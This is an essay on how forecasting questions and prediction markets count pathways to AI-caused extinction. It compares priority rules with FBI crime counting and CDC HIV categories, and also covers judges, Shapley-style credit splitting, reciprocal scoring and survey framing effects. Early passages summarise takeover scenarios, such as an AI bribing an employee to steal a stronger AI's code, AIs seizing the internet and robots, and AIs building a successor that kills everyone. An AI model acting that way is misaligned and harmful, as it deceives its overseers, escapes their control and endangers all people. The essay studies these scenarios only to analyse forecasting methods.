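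Some of Critch and Tsimerman's own stories are hard to place for this reason. In their story about AI, a social media system bribes an employee to steal the code of a more capable AI, and the two systems announce that they have taken over the internet and many of the world's robots. People who accept the new regime then fight those who reject it, and the war kills a large part of humanity. The AIs later use the survivors as raw material.

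Humans intended to kill other humans in that war, but Critch and Tsimerman still put the story under AI, describing it as one in which no human intended omnicide. But the governments in their drone war didn't intend omnicide either. An event fits a human category if humans intended to kill *some* people, yet it seems to stay under AI if no human intended to kill *everyone*. An event with a limited human war and a murderous AI can meet both conditions.

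The story about institutions has a similar problem. A robotics company releases a deadly pathogen while governments are using military force against other robotics companies. The company hopes to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip. If the governments' attacks involved an intent to kill and led to the release, a strict reader would also put this story under states.

This does little harm to the paper, which attaches no probabilities to its categories. Its stories can show that there are many ways to cause an omnicide even if a few of them belong under another heading. It would matter if someone used the five categories as the answers to a survey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI intended the killing in 60 of 100 omnicides, and that a war between states also contributed to 25 of those 60. At most 35 would be counted under AI in the published order, compared with 60 if AI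 ranked first among the intentional categories.

### Ninety years of counting only the worst crime

For most of the time since the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) began collecting national crime figures in 1930, it has used a priority rule. When several crimes happened in one incident, police departments reported only the most serious, with exceptions for arson and human trafficking. The order was murder, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, larceny (ordinary theft) and motor vehicle theft. If someone robbed and then murdered a victim, the national figures included the murder but not the robbery.

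The rule probably began as a way of coping with paper forms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS)* (2025). NIBRS, the newer system, lets police report up to ten offences per incident. The FBI can therefore apply the old rule to NIBRS data and count the offences it leaves out, as it did in *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics, 2019* (2023).

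| Offence, in ranked order | All offences | Left out under the rule | Increase without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 6,590 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Rape | 64,041 | 1,384 | 2.2% |
| Robbery | 92,934 | 569 | 0.6% |
| Aggravated assault | 337,793 | 4,000 | 1.2% |
| Larceny | 2,193,678 | 74,434 | 3.5% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 318,516 | 13,716 | 4.5% |

(The table omits burglary because the two systems also differ in how they count break-ins at storage facilities, which hides the effect of the ranking.)

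Murder ranks first and loses no cases. The two lowest-ranked crimes lose the most. But rape loses a larger percentage than robbery, which ranks below it, because the losses also depend on which crimes tend to happen together.

Other comparisons also found fairly small effects. A Bureau of Justice Statistics study of 1,131 police agencies in 2000 found that dropping the old rules raised the overall crime rate by about 2%, and the FBI's comparison for 2014 found an increase of 2.1%. A defender of priority rules could point out that the United States used one for about ninety years and that it changed most national totals by less than 5%.

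Those small changes are poor evidence for using such a rule on pathways to extinction. They were small because 88.4% of the incidents in 2019 involved only one offence, which left nothing to rank. In the illustrative joint table, only 25% of extinctions involve exactly one of the three pathways, while 62% involve two or three. Those numbers are invented, but anyone who thinks races tend to produce alignment failures will also expect a lot of overlap.

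Even in crime statistics, the rule can greatly change the counts for a small jurisdiction. The Bureau of Justice Statistics gives the example of a jurisdiction with two robberies in a year, one of them committed during a murder. The old rule leaves that one out, so switching to the new system raises the count from one robbery to two, an apparent increase of 100%.

Replacing the rule has taken decades. Police could use the new system from the late 1980s, and the FBI planned to accept only that format from January 2021. Many departments weren't ready, so the FBI went back to accepting both. In 2023, 73.2% of agencies reported in the new format and 12.0% in the old one. The Congressional Research Service thought in July 2025 that the FBI was still accepting both.

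### One infection, several possible routes

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, counts each HIV diagnosis once. Its *National HIV Surveillance System (NHSS)* ranks the ways people might have caught the virus, starting with sex between men, followed by injecting drugs, heterosexual contact with someone who has HIV or a risk factor for it, and transmission from mother to child. People with several risk factors go into whichever category comes first, with one exception: men who have had sex with men and also injected drugs have their own category.

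The CDC's *HIV/AIDS Surveillance Report* (2000) is unusually helpful because it includes both the ranked figures and a joint table, which sorts 765,559 AIDS cases among adults and adolescents by every reported combination of exposures. Adding the rows that contain an exposure gives the number of people who reported it, which we can compare with the ranked count.

| Exposure | Cases that reported it | Cases counted under it | Missing from the count |
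|---|---|---|---|
| Sex between men | 404,398 | 404,398 | 0% |
| Injecting drugs | 242,516 | 242,516 | 0% |
| Treatment for haemophilia or another clotting disorder | 5,918 | 5,190 | 12% |
| Heterosexual contact | 140,975 | 81,981 | 42% |
| Transfusion or transplant | 19,155 | 8,777 | 54% |

(The counts for sex between men and for injecting drugs both include the 48,989 men in the shared category.)

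The ranking hid far more here than in the crime figures, although the share of overlapping cases was similar (about 14% had more than one reported exposure, compared with 11.6% of criminal incidents). The overlaps were concentrated in a few low-ranked categories. For example, more than 38,000 people had injected drugs and also had heterosexual contact, and all of them were counted under drugs. So a low overall overlap doesn't guarantee that a priority rule won't seriously undercount some categories.

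With the shared category, readers can get the right total for people with AIDS who had injected drugs by adding its 48,989 men to the 193,527 people counted under injecting drugs. If the CDC had counted those men only under sex between men, the total for injecting drugs would have been 20% too low.

*Evaluating HIV Rapid/Point of Care Testing among Risk Factor Groups in Ontario* handles the same exception more neatly by putting men who both have sex with men and inject drugs in a category at the top of its list, so the ordinary rule assigns them there. A question about extinction could likewise rank "both an alignment failure and a race" above either one alone. But three pathways have four possible overlaps, and giving each its own category recreates the joint table.

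The CDC's reason for ranking HIV risk factors doesn't apply well to extinction. The technical notes to *Diagnoses of HIV Infection in the United States and Dependent Areas 2021* describe the ranking as a "presumed hierarchical order of probability". A person with two risk factors normally caught the virus by one route, and the CDC is guessing which. But if an extinction needed both a race and an alignment failure, both were causes, so there is no single route to guess.

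Even for HIV, choosing the most probable route in every case gives the wrong total. Suppose, to use an invented percentage, that injecting drugs was the true route for 80% of the 38,321 people whose only two reported exposures were injecting drugs and heterosexual contact. The ranking would assign all of them to injecting drugs, which would overcount infections from that route by about 7,700.

The CDC has also classified cases without ranking the categories. For transgender people and people with additional gender identities, the 2021 report uses "exposure category", which has a separate entry for people who report both sexual contact and injecting drugs. This classification generally doesn't treat either exposure as the more probable route of infection.

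### Does a priority rule distort the result?

The case against priority rules can be put as an argument:

1. Under a priority rule, a lower-ranked pathway's number depends on how often it overlaps with the pathways above it.
2. The question writer chooses the order, which doesn't come from anything forecasters believe about extinction.
3. Readers take a pathway's number as a measure of how much that pathway matters.
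4. Therefore priority rules mislead readers about how much the lower-ranked pathways matter.

Premise 1 is arithmetic, and the size of the effect depends on the overlap.

Premise 2 is right that the question writer chooses the order, but the choice need not be arbitrary. The FBI ranked crimes by seriousness, and the CDC ranks routes of infection by presumed probability. A question writer could likewise rank pathways by how early they usually occur. Even if forecasters agree that this order is reasonable, they haven't said that a race, ranked first, matters more than an alignment failure, ranked second, and their answers shouldn't count as evidence for that.

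The evidence for premise 3, which is a claim about readers, is indirect. Some police administrators were reluctant to adopt the new crime-reporting system because they feared it would make crime seem to rise. The FBI (2015) suggested that agencies use its comparison to explain that part of any increase came from dropping the rule. The Congressional Research Service mentions another strategy, publishing several years of figures counted both ways. So people who publish ranked figures expect the public to confuse a change in counting with a change in the world. They could be wrong, but they have more experience with such figures than people who write questions about AI extinction.

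One good defence of a priority rule is that the number it produces correctly answers the question as written. If foom is ranked first and alignment failure second, the 32% for alignment failure is the probability that an extinction involved an alignment failure and no foom. A reader who knows the rule can interpret that number correctly.

A ranking is also easy to reproduce, because two judges who agree about which pathways were present will always choose the same one. Under Manifold's instruction to choose the reason that seems most decisive, two judges can agree on every fact and still choose different answers. Under either method, judges could disagree about whether a pathway was present, such as whether nine months counts as a foom.

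An order can also serve a purpose. For example, a government agency that needs two years to respond to a dangerous AI system could do little about a foom, so it might reasonably rank foom first and look at what remains. With foom first, 32% of extinctions in the joint table would count as alignment failures and 14% as races, so at most 46% involve one of these slower problems that the agency might have time to address. The agency doesn't need to know how many fooms also involved a race. Similarly, the FBI's order guaranteed that every reported murder appeared in the murder figures.

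This defence seems to show that a priority rule is not wrong in itself. If a forecasting site has to pay out on exactly one answer, a clear ranking is probably better than an undefined "main pathway".

People quote the labels without the rule, and even the CDC does this in its summaries. The CDC's *HIV Diagnoses, Deaths, and Prevalence* (2026) attributes 6% of diagnoses in 2024 (2,426 people) to injecting drugs, without mentioning beside that figure that men who also had sex with men are in a separate category. The rule is in technical notes on another page. In the CDC figures for 2023, the category for injecting drugs has 2,492 people and the shared category has another 1,392, so someone who looked only at the first would miss 36% of the people with that risk factor.

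The CDC has kept the information needed to correct such a mistake. According to an earlier CDC account of how it classifies AIDS cases, each person gets a single category, but all the reported risks stay in the database. Under the old crime reports, a robbery that accompanied a murder was never reported to the FBI. A forecasting question that collects one ranked answer from each person also leaves out the other categories that fit, so the results can't be recalculated if the question writer later decides that the order was a bad one.

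People are likely to drop the counting rules even faster when they quote figures about AI. When the argument over extinction reached the public in September 2026, Axios introduced it with odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher" for an AI catastrophe, although those odds don't share a definition or a deadline. A survey that ranked foom first could easily lead to the headline that experts blame alignment failure for only 32% of extinctions, even though the same experts would think it was present in 70%.

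Ranked figures can affect funding. Half of each state's allocation from a large federal grant for criminal justice depends on the violent crimes that police report to the FBI, and for years those reports left out any assault that happened during a robbery. The FBI warned that the old figures might not reflect the real crime problem and that policies based on them might suffer as a result. A funder that divided its AI safety budget according to a ranked survey would take a greater risk, because pathways to extinction probably overlap far more than crimes do.

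Question writers can prevent much of this by putting the rule into the labels. If the order is foom, alignment failure, then race dynamics, the second label should be "alignment failure without foom" and the third "race dynamics with neither foom nor alignment failure". Clarke and colleagues similarly excluded certain wartime cases from their description of misuse. A reader who sees the full third label is unlikely to think its 14% covers every extinction in which companies or countries were racing. Long labels are clumsy, though, and a journalist might still shorten them.

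## Rules that use a judge, split the credit or accept several answers

A question writer who doesn't want to rank the pathways can let a judge decide, split the credit for an extinction among the pathways involved, or accept several answers as correct. Manifold has markets of each kind. Most are small, so their rules are more informative than their prices.

### Letting a judge decide

In Manifold's market *If AGI turns out to be a disaster*, traders bet on the main cause of a disaster involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people. Several causes may contribute, but only the "most central or decisive" one wins, and the judge must rely on a consensus of authoritative sources. In December 2025 the market had 12 traders and was due to close in 2035.

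Traders could choose among twelve answers. Misaligned goals stood at 21%, loss of control at 14%, no global coordination at 6%, and runaway self-improvement and weak safety protocols at 4% each. The race ending of *AI 2027* fits all five, which add up to 49%, so someone certain that the disaster would follow that story could still lose by betting on the wrong description of it. The judge is supposed to weigh the scale of a cause's impact and its role in "triggering or enabling the disaster". These criteria don't help much, since a race can enable a disaster whose scale depends on the AI's goals.

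In August 2025 the same market was listed on Manifold with 7 traders and a closing date of 11 August. Some time before December its creator settled it, although no AGI disaster had happened. A trader asked the moderators to undo this, and the market reopened with the explanation that there was no sign of a consensus that a disaster had occurred, "much less that there was a clear cause". This mistake was easy to spot, but if there had been a disaster and the creator had picked loss of control rather than misaligned goals as the cause, a trader who disagreed would have had a much weaker complaint.

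If the sources reach no clear consensus, the market resolves as N/A and traders get their mana back. This could happen often. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) includes a "hot mess" scenario, in which many factors together make AI turn out very badly for people and nobody can point to a single cause.

Returning the mana changes what the prices mean, because traders can ignore the cases in which they get it back. An answer's price then reflects only the cases with an agreed main cause. Suppose the judge applied N/A to every extinction in the joint table that involved two or more pathways. That would leave 38% of extinctions, made up of 1% with only a foom, 10% with only an alignment failure, 14% with only a race and 13% with none of the three. Alignment failure would be priced at 10/38, or 26%, although it was present in 70% of all extinctions. The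 real effect would be smaller, because experts would surely agree on a main cause in some of the overlapping cases.

The Manifold market on why humanity is still alive in 2035 also relies on a judge. In September 2025, its 28 traders put an AI winter (a collapse in AI progress) at 33%, benign superintelligence at 27%, an international moratorium at 17% and other reasons at 23%. Under the market's rules, the judge looks for the most decisive cause but settles mixed cases by the "most salient proximal cause" of survival. If a crash bankrupts most AI companies and governments then ban the rest from large training runs, the ban is the more proximal cause, but the crash may be the more decisive one.

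When asked how the market would resolve, the creator ruled on 2 July 2025 that if people are alive and no significant political restraint is in place, the answer is an AI winter, even if superintelligence is still a real possibility. The original description of that answer required that there be no threat of superintelligence. Ten years of rapid progress without a treaty or a superintelligence would therefore count as an AI winter. A day later, the creator ruled that any superintelligence counts as benign if humanity survives it, even if it has killed many people. One trader called this "an incredibly low bar" and bought 20 mana's worth, in response to the judge's ruling rather than to any new information about AI.

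### Predicting the judge

A trader in such a market needs two sets of probabilities, one for what might happen and one for what the judge would make of it:

$$P(\text{answer wins}) = \sum_{\text{cases}} P(\text{case}) \times P(\text{judge picks the answer} \mid \text{case})$$

A forecaster might accept the joint table but not know whether the judge will be an engineer or a diplomat. The engineer would pick alignment failure whenever it was present, and the diplomat would pick race dynamics whenever they were present. Both would pick foom only if it was the only one of the three. With the engineer as judge, alignment failure gets 70% and race dynamics 16%. With the diplomat, alignment failure gets 18% and race dynamics 68%. If the two are equally likely to be chosen, the forecaster should put alignment failure at 44% and race dynamics at 42%. Learning that the diplomat had been chosen would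 then cut the forecaster's figure for alignment failure from 44% to 18%, even though the forecaster had learned nothing new about AI.

A judge can still be useful, because a sensible one would ignore a foom that made no difference to anyone's death, while a ranking with foom first would not. Rulings on hypothetical cases, like those of July 2025, also make the judge easier to predict. But each ruling adds to the rules, and someone who sees only the words "AI winter" and a price won't know about it.

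### Splitting the credit

A market's creator can also split the payout among several answers in proportion to their contribution. Isaac King's market on why humanity survived AGI allows this, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky copied it with different answers in Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*. According to a trader who quoted King's rule on Manifold, the market resolves to whichever option seems closest to the explanation, but if several reasons significantly contributed, King "may resolve to a mix among them".

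Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* allows a mixture for a different reason, since a real future might fall on the border between two of its five answers. The market's creator may divide the payout in an edge case, and will choose the nearest answer if none fits. The market closes in 2150. Its 55 traders put a recognisable civilisation with great advances at 38%, AIs that act as "benevolent gods" at 34%, an AI dystopia at 18%, extinction "or similar" at 9%, and AI that has little impact at 0.7%.

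Neither market has a formula for the mix, so traders still have to predict the judge, who now chooses percentages. The simplest formula is to divide every extinction equally among the pathways present. The joint table then gives:

| Pathways present | Extinctions | Foom | Alignment failure | Race dynamics | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 30% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Foom and alignment failure | 8% | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
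| Alignment failure and race | 22% | 0 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Foom and race | 2% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Foom only | 1% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment failure only | 10% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Race only | 14% | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| None | 13% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **16** | **35** | **36** | **13** |

Race dynamics get the largest share of the credit by a small margin, although alignment failure is present in more extinctions (70% against 68%). This is because race dynamics are more often the only one of the three pathways present, and a pathway that acts alone keeps all the credit.

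The 35% for alignment failure is the average credit it receives, not the probability of any event. Alignment failure gets a third of the credit in 30% of extinctions, half in another 30% and all of it in 10%. A trader would pay 35 mana for a share that pays 100 mana times the credit alignment failure receives in the actual outcome.

### Averaging over all the rankings

Equal splitting gives each pathway the average of its shares under the six possible priority rankings of the three pathways. Foom gets 41%, 41%, 3%, 1%, 9% and 1% under these rankings, which average 16%. The averages for alignment failure and race dynamics are 35% and 36%.

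Splitting the credit equally gives the same result a question writer would get, on average, by choosing the ranking at random. When an extinction involves all three pathways, each ranks highest in two of the six possible orders, so on average it gets a third of the credit. When an extinction involves two, each outranks the other in half of the orders, so it gets half.

The average is also an example of the Shapley value, Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing what a group earns among its members. Members join one at a time, and each gets credit for what their arrival adds. Since that amount depends on the order in which they join, the method averages over every order. Here the members are pathways, and the group's earnings are the extinctions that involve at least one of them. Each pathway adds the extinctions that involve it but no earlier pathway, which are the ones a priority rule with that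 order would give it.

Economists know the same calculation from museum passes. A city sells a pass that admits visitors to many museums and has to divide the money among them. Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2023), in *Order preservation with dummies in the museum pass problem*, describe three conditions that together leave only one possible rule, provided every visitor goes to at least one museum:

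- Museums with exactly the same visitors get the same amount.
- A museum that nobody visits gets nothing.
- Dividing the money for two groups of visitors separately gives the same result as dividing it all at once.

That rule splits the price of each pass equally among the museums its holder visited. The calculation in the table is the same, with pathways in place of museums and extinctions in place of pass holders.

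When someone buys a pass and stays at home, the museums still have to share that money, and Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano prove that no rule can then meet all three conditions. One of their alternatives divides the money from unused passes equally among all the museums. Applied to the 13% of extinctions that involve none of the three pathways, this rule would add 4.3 percentage points to each pathway. Foom would rise from 16% to about 20%, even though none of the added extinctions involved foom. A question about extinction can avoid this by including "none of these" as an answer, because the probability doesn't all have to go to the listed pathways.

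Epidemiologists have used the same averaging to stop percentages from adding up to more than the whole. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* cites a study that attributed 41.2% of chronic cough to smoking and 51.2% to smoking and workplace dust combined. If smoking is counted first, dust gets the remaining 10.0%. Dust would probably get more if it were counted first. Averaging each factor's share over both orders removes the advantage of being counted first, and the two averages add up to 51.2%.

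### What an equal split assumes

The three conditions seem harmless, but equal splitting also assumes that only a pathway's presence matters. Suppose an extinction involved all three pathways, and that it needed the alignment failure plus either the foom or the race. Equal splitting gives each pathway a third of the credit. Shapley's method, applied to what was needed, adds the pathways one at a time in every possible order and credits the one that completes a combination sufficient for extinction. Alignment failure does so in four of the six orders, and foom and the race in one each, so alignment failure gets about 67% of the credit and the others about 17% each.

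So the Shapley value can divide blame in more than one way, depending on how one defines the payoff for a group of pathways. Defining it means choosing between presence and necessity, the same choice question writers face with "main pathway".

The split also depends on how finely the question writer divides the pathways. In the AGI disaster market, misaligned goals and loss of control are separate answers. Suppose two such answers replaced alignment failure in the joint table, and both were present in the same 70% of extinctions. Each would get its own share of every overlapping case. Together they would get 45%, compared with 35% for alignment failure alone, and race dynamics would fall from 36% to about 30%, even though nobody's beliefs about extinction had changed.

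Equal splitting still seems fairer than an arbitrary ranking because it doesn't favour a pathway for its place on the list, so it is a reasonable way to divide a payout. But it has the same weakness as a ranking when used to describe what forecasters believe, because a pathway's share depends on both how often it occurs and how often others occur alongside it.

### Letting several answers win

Kendiukhov's market on which organisations would be responsible for the AI that wipes out humanity had 9 traders in May 2026 and closes in 2100. Its prices added up to 365%. When Kendiukhov announced the market in *AI Doom Markets*, its title used the singular "organization". He said he would pick Anthropic if he had to choose one, because he expected it to be the first to launch self-improving AI. In April 2026 he told a trader on Manifold that "many" answers could be right, and changed "organization"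 in the title to "organizations".

The main rule still refers to the organisation behind the system that was "most causally responsible". Another rule covers extinctions caused by several AI systems, and under it every organisation whose system was a necessary contributor is to blame. That is a but-for test, so on a literal reading neither organisation behind the twin systems released in March and May is to blame, because neither system was necessary. Whoever applies the rules would then have to use the main one and choose between two equally deadly systems.

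Kendiukhov's market also has a rule for an AI that other AIs built, which assigns responsibility to whoever made the last human-designed system in the chain. In *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AIs build the successor that kills everyone, so the companies behind both could be right answers. But AI has taken over all of OpenBrain's coding by then, and it isn't obvious which of its models was the last one that humans designed. The market also holds the developer responsible if people misuse its AI to kill everyone, unless the AI played only a trivial role.

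For pathways, a market with several possible winners would give each pathway the full probability that it was present. A forecaster with the joint table in mind would give these answers under the different rules:

| Rule | Foom | Alignment failure | Race dynamics | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking: foom, alignment failure, race | 41% | 32% | 14% | 13% | 100% |
| Judge: engineer or diplomat, equally likely | 1% | 44% | 42% | 13% | 100% |
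| Equal split | 16% | 35% | 36% | 13% | 100% |
| Several answers | 41% | 70% | 68% | 13% | 192% |

A rule that accepts several answers lets people avoid choosing between a race and an alignment failure, but it needs a threshold for when each counts as present. If a race counts as present whenever two companies compete, it will be present in almost every extinction scenario, and its share won't be very informative.

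### If nobody survives to apply the rule

A resolution rule defines what forecasters are estimating and determines whom to pay. Extinction prevents only the payment. A ranking, an equal split and a rule that accepts several answers all turn the joint table into definite numbers, so forecasters can work out the right answer even though nobody will ever apply the rule. With a judge, forecasters have to guess the verdict of an imaginary person, because after an extinction there would be no judge and no consensus of authoritative sources.

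Nobody can collect on a correct bet on extinction, so these markets work as polls weighted by mana. If humanity survives, people who bet on how AI will kill everyone gain nothing either, because their question has no answer and the sensible way to close the market is to return the mana.

Traders can still try to buy at 20% and sell at 30%, but then they are predicting what other traders will think. One trader on Yudkowsky's market complained that an answer's price was much too high, "but it's a keynesian beauty contest". The economist John Maynard Keynes had compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers choose. Moving a price can take very little mana, and the site showed another trader that spending 3 mana would move an answer from 0% to 10%.

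The AGI disaster market has a subtler problem, because only some of the disasters it covers would leave survivors, and traders can collect only if they survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misaligned goals are the main cause of 50 out of 100 disasters, and that 40 of those 50 kill everyone. Job losses are the main cause of another 10, other causes account for the remaining 40, and all of these leave survivors. Traders could then collect in 60 cases, including 10 caused mainly by misaligned goals and 10 caused mainly by job losses. A trader who cared only about winning would value those two answers equally, even though misaligned goals cause five times as many disasters.

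Some markets settle by their own prices instead of waiting for the outcome. The creator of the "Which AI future" market plans to use its probabilities as a guide when resolving it, unless they seem mistaken or manipulated, and calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market". *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares a market that settles by its own final price to a bubble, because nothing outside the market anchors the price. One market that settled this way correctly predicted 75% of the results of repeated experiments. But its traders had been betting on the real results, and its organisers switched to the final prices only because the repeat experiments took too long.

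### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring tries to get accurate forecasts from a beauty contest, in which people are rewarded for predicting others' answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into two groups that can't communicate, and paying each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and aim for the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth as well as possible.

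They tested this in June 2021 on ten questions whose answers would be known by the end of the month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. After exclusions, the sample was 1,284 people recruited online. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments). In a third group, prizes were awarded at random. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is more accurate.

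| What the prizes rewarded | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random draw) | 433 | −0.34 |
| Accuracy | 423 | −0.53 |
| Matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |

The people paid for accuracy and those paid for matching the panel did about equally well, and both groups beat the one given random prizes. On a second measure, which also accounted for how uncertain people were, the group paid for accuracy did slightly better (−0.61 against −0.51, where lower is better). This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder on questions like these. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the participants were predicting a panel that knew more than they did, with a median error of −0.87.

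The method has other weaknesses, several of which Karger, Monrad and colleagues discuss. If three people win a prize for giving the same number, they can all win by answering zero without doing any research. Someone who knows an important fact that the other group has missed does better by ignoring it. Friends in different groups can agree on an answer beforehand. Large anonymous teams of serious forecasters make these problems less likely. If 50 people on the other team each have an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%.

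Large teams don't help if everyone makes the same mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring for questions about extinction but acknowledge that it has no objective truth to score against, "only intersubjective truth". They call such scores a silver standard and want to check them against questions whose answers become known.

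### What happened in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. On questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money rewarded things other than predicting extinction, including persuasive arguments and correct guesses about others' answers. Participants could therefore win money even though nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction.

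The forecasters who were best at predicting others gave lower probabilities of extinction. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median probability that AI causes human extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100:

| Group | All | Top fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

These results are weak evidence that better forecasters are less worried, partly because the top fifth of the experts was only five people. Superforecasters also scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts'. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have discussed forecasts a lot, so their advantage may reflect how well they know each other's opinions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of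 existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people most concerned about AI overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would be. That lowers their reciprocal scores whether or not they are right about AI.

Later results give a reason to be cautious about agreement among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that now have answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Someone who expected it, and whose prize depended on matching the superforecasters, would have lost money by saying so. Across the 38 questions, accuracy was not clearly related to how high people thought the risk of extinction was.

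A newer design may reduce some of these problems. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which people forecast one after another, with some chance of the market ending after each forecast. All but the last few people are paid according to how well their forecasts match the final one, whose author has seen all the others. The paper proves that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by being dishonest if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes, among other things, that each forecaster's private evidence is independent of everyone else's once we know the true answer. People who think about AI extinction tend to read the same essays and argue with the same people, so their errors probably aren't independent.

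Even the ideal version can't fix a question that leaves "main pathway" undefined. Reciprocal scoring relies on people who all aim for the truth reaching the same answer. Whether an extinction would involve a race has a true answer, even if nobody survives to learn it, but without a rule for overlapping cases, there may be no true answer to whether the race was the main pathway. Two groups could still both put alignment failure at 60%, and all win prizes, because each knows that people in the field usually give that figure.

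## How the list of options changes the answers, and what surveys have found

Even when everyone understands the resolution rule, the probability people give a pathway depends on which other pathways are listed. People will probably give "misuse" a lower probability as a single option than they would give in total to "terrorists", "a dictator" and "other misuse", although the three options together cover the same cases. Splitting a category like this is called unpacking. Psychologists have studied its effects since the 1970s, mostly with much easier questions than how AI might cause human extinction.

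### Cars that won't start

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might not start into branches. One group of experienced mechanics saw seven branches: a weak battery, starting system faults, ignition system faults, fuel system faults, other engine problems, vandalism, and all other problems. They imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. A second group did the same with a diagram that left out three branches.

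The cases from the missing branches should have moved to "all other problems". Only about half did, and the mechanics put the rest under the branches they could still see. The effect was larger among people who weren't mechanics. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two.

A survey about extinction could go wrong in the same way. With foom ranked first and alignment failure second, the illustrative joint table gives foom 41%, alignment failure 32%, race dynamics 14% and none of these 13%. If the survey left out race dynamics, "none of these" should rise to 27%. If respondents behaved like the mechanics, "none of these" would rise to only 20%, and foom and alignment failure would gain the other 7 points between them without justification.

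Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of causes that aren't in front of them, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. Failing to think of unlisted causes was quite a general problem, and uncertainty about branches could add to it. Both seem likely to matter for AI. A respondent who doesn't see race dynamics on the list may forget about races, or may count them under alignment failure because races often lead to it.

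In an experiment from *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still put too few of the missing cases in the catch-all category.

### Descriptions that bring more to mind

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains such results by assuming that people judge descriptions of events, and not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that description A is true rather than description B is

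$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

where $s$ is the support. If A is a broad category and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are non-overlapping parts that make it up, the theory says that

$$s(A)\ \le\ s(A_1 \text{ or } A_2)\ \le\ s(A_1)+s(A_2)$$

So mentioning the parts of a category can raise its support, and judging the parts separately can raise it further.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "misuse" has a support of 2 and "something other than misuse" has a support of 8. Misuse then gets 2/10, or 20%. If the question lists "misuse by terrorists, by a dictator or by anyone else" and its support rises to 3, misuse gets 3/11, or 27%. If the question instead lists the alternatives to misuse, and their support rises from 8 to 12, misuse falls to 2/14, or 14%.

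Tversky and Koehler asked students about the causes of death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a single category gave it 58% on average. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. More than 90% of American deaths at the time were natural, so the longer list produced the more accurate answer. When splitting a category changes its total, the total from the shorter list isn't necessarily the right one.

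The students might reasonably have taken a researcher's mention of heart disease as a hint that it is a common cause of death. To remove any such hint, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

The effect was weaker when people estimated frequencies ("how many out of 100?") than when they estimated probabilities. It can also reverse. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018) reviews experiments in which splitting an event into one unlikely example and a remainder lowered its judged probability. A survey that described misuse as one unlikely example "or any other misuse" might therefore make misuse seem less likely than if it had given no example.

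### The pull towards equal shares

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) suggests that when people have to divide 100% among several options, they start by giving every option the same probability and then don't adjust enough for what they know. Each option would start at 50% if there were two and at about 17% if there were six.

A simple way to write this down is

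$$\text{answer}=(1-w)\times\text{belief}+w\times\frac{1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of options and $w$ is the strength of the pull. Suppose $w$ is 30% and someone believes that alignment failure was the main pathway in half of all extinctions. With two options, the answer is 50%. With six options it is 40%, and with ten it is 38%. (The real effect need not follow such a neat formula, but the formula is useful for checking how large it would have to be.)

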